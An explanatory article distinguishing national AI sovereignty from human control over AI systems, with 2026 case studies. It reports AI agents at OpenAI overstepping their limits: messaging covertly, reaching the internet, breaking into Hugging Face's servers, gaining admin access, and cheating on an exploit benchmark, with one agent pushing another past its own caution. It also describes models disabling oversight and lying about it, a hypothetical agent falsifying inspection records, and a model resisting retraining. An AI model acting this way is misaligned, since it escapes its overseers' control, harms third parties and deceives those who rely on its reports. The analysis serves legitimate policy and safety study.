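# National control of AI and human control over AI systems

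## What do national control and human control of AI mean?

National control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's power to obtain, run, regulate or refuse AI without depending on a foreign government or company. Governments that want this power call the goal AI sovereignty. Human control is people's ability to direct, oversee, correct and stop an AI system, whoever owns it. When people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, researchers call the situation loss of control.

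An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, code or images, usually in ways it learned from data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that store what it learned. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It may create files, act on the web or hand work to other agents.

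Many developers keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) private and sell access to the model, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. It also notes that releasing weights is irreversible and that users can fairly easily remove a model's safeguards (the measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse). An open-weight model gives a country with no frontier developer capable AI that neither a foreign company nor anyone else can take away.

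### AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty grew out of earlier ideas about sovereignty over the internet. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces it through China's "cyber sovereignty" and the European Union's "digital sovereignty". China's version, set out in a 2010 white paper, widened state control over information, while the EU's covers choice and agency for society as a whole. AI sovereignty extends these claims to everything an AI system depends on.

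Recent definitions treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Chatham House, a London policy institute, defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives a more specific definition, which requires enough operational autonomy over data, computing power, the adaptation of models and "safety controls". Including safety controls brings sovereignty close to human control, but a state that is free to choose its controls may still choose ones that don't work.

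Governments also disagree about how much independence sovereignty requires. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates a "harder" notion, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage over what it buys from others. Tanner and colleagues judge the hard version infeasible for almost any country. Chatham House rules it out even for the United States and China, because the supply chains are too entangled. Tanner and colleagues rate China a leader in every layer of AI production and the United States in every layer except physical inputs, but a country can lead in a layer without being able to supply it alone. For example, they base both countries' ratings in chips on design.

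The remaining option is for a state to manage its dependence, which Tanner and colleagues call "managed interdependence". A government maps its dependencies layer by layer, picks the ones it can realistically change, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and writes technical standards and contracts that let it switch between them. Stanford HAI similarly describes the aim as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them if necessary. It also says the weakness of this softer approach is a false sense of security, since vendors keep their strategic leverage. This is the version of national control that concerns middle powers, which are states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer. In practice, that means most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

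CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the common picture of AI as a cake of five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and argues for adding talent, capital, research, governance and security, which policy discussions often neglect. The layers that come up most in national strategies are these:

- chips, meaning the processors that train and run models, together with the minerals and electricity they need
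- data centres, with their networks and cloud services
- models, which a country can train itself, adapt from open weights or rent
- data, including material in the national language and records about citizens
- staff able to build, adapt and test AI systems
- law, meaning the power to set rules and standards for AI and to enforce them on suppliers

Sovereignty over even one layer can be hard to judge. Stanford HAI observes that sovereignty over computing power may refer to the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it or the nationality of the chip supplier. A foreign-owned data centre that stands on home soil and runs on foreign chips is sovereign only in the first sense. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) also distinguishes legal sovereignty, or formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe,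 decide and act across the infrastructure. Operational sovereignty is the closest concept in this literature to human control, but it applies to the infrastructure, and a government could have full command of its data centres while understanding little about the model running in them.

The goals vary as much as the layers. Stanford HAI's examples include Chile and Taiwan, which fund home-grown open-source models for cultural autonomy, and France and Brazil, which build the capacity to regulate. Companies also use the word, usually to mean running AI on their own premises and avoiding dependence on a vendor, with no nation involved.

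### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. It describes loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

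Loss of control in this sense means that a system is outside anyone's control, so it does not include cases where some people can still direct the system and stop it. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and runs it, the owner loses control of that copy, but the thief gains it. Similarly, if a supplier switches off a government's AI service, the supplier still controls the system.

How permanent the loss must be is less settled. The same report's glossary keeps the 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) objected in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this left open whether loss of control includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The newer wording about extreme cost includes such cases.

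Stix and colleagues contrast the International AI Safety Report's definition with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets a far lower bar for loss of control. The Code describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the Code, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but it was not under the Report's definition, because people regained control easily.

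Their own solution is to speak of degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then ranked these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop both the system and the harm it has set going). Three degrees came out:

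- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold from a United States government risk assessment.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

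The scheme is useful as vocabulary, though Stix and colleagues call its boundaries inexact. They used the same economic estimate for persistence as for severity because the scenarios rarely included separate information on persistence, so the chart's two axes in effect measure one thing. A failure that did little damage but that nobody could ever reverse would have no proper place on the chart.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already assured, and to achieve them reliably. Control, they say, requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

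Control is therefore always relative to a holder and a level, so one group can have it while another has lost it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do what they set out to do, even though no AI has taken control of them.

This definition is the most carefully built, and for some purposes the best, because it includes harms that don't require very advanced AI. It is also broad enough to cover national control. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a government has lost control if it cannot reach its goals because a foreign firm has withdrawn a model, and also if its own model does not follow its operators' instructions. Distinguishing these two cases requires a narrower definition. Defining loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system stays close to the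 European wording, and Stix and colleagues' degrees of loss of control can be used to describe how severe a given case is.

### Active and passive loss

People can lose control of AI because a system works against them or because they hand over decisions themselves. In active loss of control, the system undermines the measures meant to control it, for example by concealing what it does, giving its overseers false information, copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues argue that this can happen only if the system has the necessary capabilities, has a propensity to use them in this way, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing and permission to run code has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

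The propensity most often discussed is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Such goals can arise without anyone deliberately building them in. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. In other cases, the goal that developers specify poorly represents what they want. A person could also trigger a loss of control by ordering a system to escape it, and Stix and colleagues add that malfunctions would still happen even if misalignment were solved.

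Some of the behaviour has been observed in laboratory tests. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. Because the instruction encouraged extreme measures, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it unprompted.

Bengio and colleagues define passive loss of control as a scenario in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions or other important functions of society. This can happen without a hostile or misaligned system. Casper and Mindermann describe a gradual version, in which AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Each step may be sensible by itself, but eventually the people nominally in charge no longer have the skill, time or information to overrule the systems.

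The evidence here comes from studies of individuals. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI support, and a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. These findings show that individuals rely on AI and can get out of practice, but it remains conjecture that a whole society would gradually lose the ability to take decisions back.

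Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether they include passive loss. Casper and Mindermann include it. Bengio and colleagues set it aside in their main chapter on the subject, and Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. A comparison with national control has to include passive loss, because governments decide how much of their own work to delegate to AI.

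### The two kinds of control side by side

A state exercises national control of AI through ownership, procurement and law. People have human control of an AI system if they can actually correct or stop it, even if they are engineers at a company on another continent. A country that rents a model from abroad can therefore have very little national control over it while the model remains under firm human control.

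National control and human control also apply to different things. National control is mostly about supply, from chips to staff, and the terms on which a country gets it. Human control is about what a running system does and whether it changes course when someone tells it to. Owning the supply does not guarantee human control. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit, and this also applies to a state that trains its own model.

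A state protects national control against other governments and foreign companies. Tanner and colleagues list the usual fears, including disruption, surveillance, foreign laws that apply to a country's data, and providers whose home government compels them to cooperate. Governments and companies have interests, so a state can bargain with them, threaten them or take its business elsewhere. In active loss of control, the opponent is the AI system itself, and trade sanctions don't work on it. Passive loss of control comes from convenience and the pressure to keep up with others who delegate more, so there is no opponent.

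National control fails when a provider cuts off access or changes the price, or when an export ban stops the delivery of chips. The AI may still work for others exactly as its makers intended. Human control fails when the AI does something that its operators did not intend and cannot reliably prevent. They may find out late if the AI conceals its actions, because the evidence they would use to detect the failure is then unreliable.

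A country that loses national control of AI can try to regain it by finding other suppliers, building domestic capacity or making new agreements. These methods are familiar, but they are expensive and can take years, and in some layers of the AI stack a country may never succeed. Some losses of human control can be repaired in an afternoon, while others can't be reversed at all. Publishing a model's weights doesn't fit neatly into this contrast, because it can increase the national control of every country that downloads the model, and no country can undo it.

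The two kinds of control are most alike in that both include a power to refuse. A government with national control can keep an AI system out of its ministries and hospitals. That protects those institutions from the system's mistakes, but it does not stop the system from running elsewhere.

National control and human control both come in degrees, and a state may have strong control over one layer and none over another. Treating each kind of control as simply present or absent gives four combinations.

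| | People can reliably direct, correct and stop the AI | People cannot reliably direct, correct or stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has national control** | The state obtains and runs AI on its own terms, and its operators can correct the system or switch it off. | The state obtains and runs AI on its own terms, but neither its operators nor anyone else can reliably correct or stop the system. |
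| **The state lacks national control** | The state depends on a foreign government or company, whose staff can correct the system or switch it off. | The state depends on a foreign government or company, which cannot reliably correct or stop the system either. |

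## Can a country have one kind of control without the other?

A country can have either kind of control without the other, and both cases occurred in the summer of 2026. In June the United States government cut off other countries' access to two American AI models that their developer could direct and stop. In July an American company discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's computers without being told to.

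### The export order of June 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards around those skills. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

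Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could make exceptions only with a government licence.

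Americans lost access too, although the order did not target them. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking nationality at login would not have been enough. Many companies had built Anthropic's models into their own software, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the ban could also cover foreign employees who used a model through such tools. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

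Lutnick's letter contained few details about the danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out its two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In Axios' *Scoop* on the order, an administration official attributed it to another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos, or get past its safeguards. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model now had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

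The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but law professor Théodore Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that raised the alarm was misleading, for much the same reason.

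Lawyers also doubted that the order was valid. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or source code, and that export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department itself took this view in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). These legal objections did not help countries that relied on the models, because they had lost access long before any court could rule.

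The government eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

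Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 went back only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for other partners, including those abroad.

*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected reactions from European politicians, several of whom called for more investment in AI at home. The British MP Al Carns said that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been running pilots. The model was three days old, so few of them can have come to depend on it, and the practical damage was probably small. It mattered more that the episode showed Britain had no say over whether British users could keep the model, even though its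 AI safety institute, one of the world's best-known, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

Christakis rejects the claim, common in Europe at the time, that Washington had used a "kill switch" against its allies. He thinks the administration wanted the models offline for everybody. It had no clear legal power to stop Americans from using an American model at home, so it used export controls, which happen to distinguish between people by nationality. This account is convincing for 12 June but fits the following weeks less well, since approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back while allied ones were still waiting.

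According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, others saw the order as punishment for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". If they were right, other countries lost access because of a dispute they had no part in. A country lacks national control over a foreign model if it cannot keep the model running when the supplier's government objects, whether the objection is to that country, the supplier or the model.

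People kept control of both models throughout the dispute. The government was worried about misuse, and nobody claimed that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had acted on its own. A jailbreak weakens the developer's control, but it gives that control to the user, who is also a person. Within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic withdrew a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which is good evidence that it could stop the model.

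Christakis describes the order as, in substance, an act of AI-safety enforcement carried out with the wrong legal tool. On this reading, other countries lost national control because one government used its power to have a model stopped. That was possible only because customers used the models through services that Anthropic could cut off. If they had held copies of the weights, they could have kept running the model, and nobody could have recalled it.

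### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

National capability in AI does not guarantee human control over it. The United States leads in nearly every layer of AI production, but the American company OpenAI failed to keep agents it was testing within their limits. In May and June 2026, the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to work separately on many of their tasks, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a message for others on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May.

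An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later dealt with it did not understand how far it went. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

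OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The test at the centre of the incident, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions elsewhere, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other came from those 198.

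Their search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Starting on 10 July, the agents broke into its systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but they did not know which model it used.

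OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Staff began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. In later updates to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and ended researchers' access to it.

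Nobody at OpenAI had asked for any of this. The agents were supposed to solve the tasks, but they ended up looking for the answers any way they could. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the later effort did not raise their scores. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. One of them wrote that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

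OpenAI could not reliably direct or constrain the agents, and its repairs in early July failed within days. It could still stop them, and did once it understood what was happening. This counts as a loss of control in the broad sense given in section 1, but not under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could still regain control without extreme difficulty or loss. It looks like a deviation, the mildest degree on Stix and colleagues' scale.

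### The UN panel's conclusions

The United Nations General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to inform policy without prescribing it. On 21 September the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief about the incident. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, a report by outside investigators and wider research.

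In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to act on it, and the opportunity to do so had now occurred together outside a laboratory. These are the three conditions for active loss of control from section 1. The panel also concluded that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it does. People stopped these agents, but the panel believes this does not guarantee that they will be able to stop more capable ones.

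The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax. It made no recommendations, though it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. This caution seems right. One incident can establish that agents sometimes behave this way outside a laboratory experiment, but we can't tell from it how often they do, and it gives us little idea of what a much more capable system would do.

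### Was it misalignment or carelessness?

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel misread a company's familiar failure of secure design and oversight, which happened to involve AI agents. According to the paper, the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. Harmful shortcuts are the logical result, it argues, when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules. The paper contends that calling this misalignment moves the blame from the company to the model and turns a question of legal responsibility into a technical problem.

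They also object to how the panel interpreted the agents' messages and reasoning. They say such text reflects what is plausible given the training data and context, so it is poor evidence of motives. And they see no need for a disputed theory about catastrophe, because holding companies liable for their conduct is reason enough to act.

Much of OpenAI's account supports them. The company had signs of trouble in late May, but restarted the tests in July with reduced safeguards and without understanding those signs. Its alarm went off three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The panel also accepts this part of the criticism, writing in its press release that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But the panel worries more that agents trained the way developers train them today may develop their own aims, deliberately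 disobey safety rules and hide what they have done.

OpenAI trained the agents, and it found that one training run had rewarded them for probing the limits of their surroundings. But OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could solve the tasks, and it did not want them to break into another company. The agents were misaligned in the same sense as the coin-collecting agent in section 1, which had also done what its training taught it to do. This weakens the claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do.

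Tucker and colleagues have a better point about the reasoning text. OpenAI's evidence that cheating increased during training comes partly from automated monitors that read this text, so anyone who distrusts the text should give that evidence less weight. The evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on the text, because Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in its own logs.

Misalignment therefore explains why the agents tried to get out, and carelessness explains why they succeeded and why it took so long for anyone to stop them. Better security might have prevented the damage, but OpenAI would still have had agents that looked for ways around its restrictions.

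National control and human control are distinct under either explanation. If the cause was misalignment, American ownership of the model, the data centres and the company did not change what the agents had learned. If the cause was carelessness, the people who failed to supervise the agents were in the country with the most AI capability, and there is no reason to think that a state-owned laboratory with the same habits would have done better.

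How useful national control is after an incident depends on what caused it. If carelessness was the main problem, a government with real power over its AI companies could do a good deal to prevent the next incident. If training itself produces agents that evade their limits, the government would need its companies to solve a technical problem that nobody has solved yet. Tucker and colleagues want to rely on liability, which a state can impose far more easily on a company within its reach. The panel notes that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to pay.

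On 26 June, while Lutnick was deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5, agents inside OpenAI gained administrator-level access to one of the company's internal services. At about the same time, OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The US government was closely controlling who could use American models, but neither it nor OpenAI's leaders knew what OpenAI's unreleased model was doing.

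### The other two combinations

The United States is also an example of a country with both kinds of control. In late June, its government could decide who used Mythos 5, and Anthropic could correct the model or switch it off. The country therefore had both kinds of control over one company's model and only national control over another's. It makes more sense to ask which kind of control a country has over a particular AI system than whether it has control of AI in general.

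Smaller countries can have both kinds of control too, if they choose modest uses. For example, a tax office could sort incoming letters with an open-weight model running on its own servers, so no foreign supplier could take the model away. The model would be unable to send anything out of the building, and clerks would check a sample of its work every day. If it started misfiling letters, they could turn it off and sort the post by hand.

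Hugging Face did something comparable at the scale of a company. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. Independence from outside providers helped them understand what an AI system had done, although the system that needed controlling was not the model they used to investigate.

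A country can also lack both. Suppose a port authority rents an AI agent from a foreign company to schedule ships and customs inspections. The agent clears ships faster by recording inspections that never took place. The supplier retrains it, but a few weeks later the false records return in a form that is harder to spot. Only the supplier has the access needed to alter the agent, and the port can't easily stop using it because the staff who once did the scheduling have left. A national programme might replace the foreign agent with a domestic one that no other government could switch off. If its developers trained it in the same way, it would still clear ships that no one had inspected.

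## Why are the two kinds of control so easily confused?

People confuse national control of AI with human control over it partly because debates about both use the same terms. "Kill switch", "sovereignty" and "controllable" mean one thing in debates about dependence on foreign technology and another in debates about AI safety. National control can also look like evidence of human control, because a government that owns a model, runs it domestically and has had it trained on the nation's values seems certain to be in charge of it.

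### Words with two meanings

In European debate, "kill switch" usually means Washington's power to cut Europe off from American technology. Euronews' *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch* (2026) used the phrase this way three days after the export order of June 2026. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the fear overblown because the White House can pressure its allies without hurting America's most profitable companies. But Europeans have no promise of continued access. According to Reiners, Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked for one when he went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains, but he did not get it.

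In debates about AI safety, a kill switch is a way for people to stop an AI system that is causing harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it to the emergency shutdown systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. US lawmakers want AI kill switches, but *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and what would justify using them.

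The kill switch that some European politicians want removed is sometimes the same one that safety researchers want to build. The ability that let Anthropic withdraw its models in June would also let it stop a dangerous one. A country that runs its own copy of a model doesn't depend on the developer to keep it available, but then someone in that country must be able to shut it down.

The British government rejected a kill switch for dangerous AI in September 2026. Ministers argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposted a BBC report. The switch would have given Britain more national control over the models people use there without giving anyone human control over a model running abroad.

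"Sovereignty" is also used for both kinds of control. In *AI Sovereignty*, Chen applies the word to nations and is worried about other countries and multinational companies. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) applies it to humanity as a whole and warns that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. Every government could be sovereign in Chen's sense while humanity lost its sovereignty in Marshall's, if ministers approved whatever their AI systems recommended.

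Chinese policy uses *kekong* ("controllable") for both kinds of control. The clearest case is Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he called for AI hardware and basic software that are *zizhu kekong*, or "autonomously controllable". Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reads this as a call for independence from foreign suppliers and platforms. Later in the speech, when discussing the risks of AI, Xi said that the technology itself must be safe, reliable and controllable. The Chinese text, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, uses *kekong* in both places. Chinese readers can tell from the added *zizhu* that Xi means self-reliance, but someone who sees only "controllable" in an English summary could easily confuse the two goals.

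The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states the two goals separately. It says that countries supplying AI should respect other countries' sovereignty, and that research organisations should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the English version, "controllable" appears in a passage about preventing risks, so the word has the safety meaning.

A more recent essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, goes further on safety. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], November 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country's safety controls or emergency measures are enough to deal with such risks, which means that national control does not guarantee human control.

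The essay quotes Xi's call to keep AI "safe and controllable" but never uses *zizhu kekong*. It applies *zizhu* ("autonomous") to machines, as in autonomous agents and weapons. The same word therefore describes both the independence China wants for itself and the independence people fear in AI.

Qing Yuan also defends the right of sovereign states to choose their own way of governing AI, and rejects a single set of rules for everyone. This is compatible with the essay's warning about losing control as long as each country's choices mainly affect that country. But if the dangers cross borders as easily as the essay says, one country's lax rules are a problem for all the others. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that the journal's website 求是网 published on 27 November, includes the warning but leaves out the passage on states' rights.

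### Ownership, location and values

Better vocabulary would not remove the confusion, because three common inferences lead from national control to human control. Each contains some truth.

The simplest confusion is between owning an AI system and being obeyed by it. An owner has the right to give the system instructions, have it retrained or shut it down, and no foreign supplier can overrule these decisions. But ownership is a legal relationship between people. It determines who may instruct the system, while training largely determines whether the system follows those instructions. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, but nobody at the company wanted them to do so.

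*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, attributes that incident partly to American policy, which it says leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. This may be right, but it is a reason for stricter rules for developers, and a country can own its AI without having such rules.

In *The Sovereignty Trap*, Orlowski describes the same mistake in Southeast Asia as a "politics of possession", in which governments value AI systems for being "ours" and neglect whether they are reliable or governable. By control, Orlowski mostly means a state's practical power to set the terms on which it uses AI, which is still national control. But Orlowski also wants states to build the capacity to test AI systems themselves, which is useful for human control too.

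Another inference is that a country can oversee an AI system because it runs on the country's soil. If a data centre is in the country, inspectors can visit it, a court can order its operator to preserve records, and the authorities can cut the power in an emergency. If the model ran abroad, they would need help from a foreign company or government. This is a real advantage, but people can have access to the machines without knowing what the model is doing. OpenAI had full access but understood what its agents had done only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

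The location of the servers also does not limit where an agent can act. An agent running in a data centre in Lyon could rent computing power in Singapore or send messages to people in Brazil. French inspectors could examine the servers in Lyon, but they would need help to find out what the agent had done elsewhere.

The third inference, "it reflects our values, so it is aligned", depends on another word with two meanings. Chen lists "value alignment" among the cultural aspects of AI sovereignty, meaning that AI systems should fit a nation's values, ethical norms and expectations. When safety researchers call a system aligned, they usually mean that it pursues the goals its developers and users intended.

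Cultural fit has practical value. A school has good reason to want an AI tutor that knows the national language and curriculum, and a court would want an assistant that knows the country's law. But a model can answer every question about national history correctly and still falsify a record when that is the easiest way to finish a task. Conversely, a foreign model with unfamiliar opinions may carry out its user's instructions faithfully. Zhong Yan makes the related point that a model may still act unsafely even if everything it says is safe.

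Training a model to hold national values might make it harder to correct. Suppose a government has a model trained to defend the government's idea of the national interest, then loses an election, and the new government wants to retrain the model. This may be easy if the original training only taught the model to say certain things. But if the model acquired the old government's goals, it could try to prevent retraining in order to protect them. The training would then have succeeded as cultural alignment but left people with less control over the model.

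### What a sovereignty score measures

Official scores can add to the confusion because they turn national control into a number that looks like a measure of control in general. The most detailed public example is the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a method for comparing providers of cloud services, which are computing power, storage and software used over a network. The Commission wrote it for a tender to supply the EU's own institutions. It awarded the €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

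The current version, 1.2.1, dates from October 2025. It has eight objectives, and the European Commission gives each a weight:

| Objective | Weight | What assessors look at |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Where the provider's decision-makers, owners and finance are, and whether it could carry on without its vendors |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Which country's law applies, and whether foreign authorities could demand data |
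| Data and AI | 10% | Who can read the data, where it is stored, and whether AI models are developed and run under EU control |
| Operational | 15% | Whether people in the EU can run and maintain the service, or move to another one |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open-source software and independence in high-performance computing |
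| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, security monitoring within the EU and independent audits |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use, emissions and recycling |

For each objective, assessors divide a bidder's points by the maximum and multiply by the objective's weight. A company with full marks everywhere except the supply chain, where it gets half, would score 90% overall. Legal and security matters have a low weight partly because the tender already included other safeguards.

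Each bidder also gets an assurance level for every objective. The levels run from SEAL-0 to SEAL-4, where SEAL stands for Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level:

- *SEAL-0*: parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- *SEAL-1*: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and outsiders still have exclusive control.
- *SEAL-2*: EU law applies, but important foreign dependencies remain.
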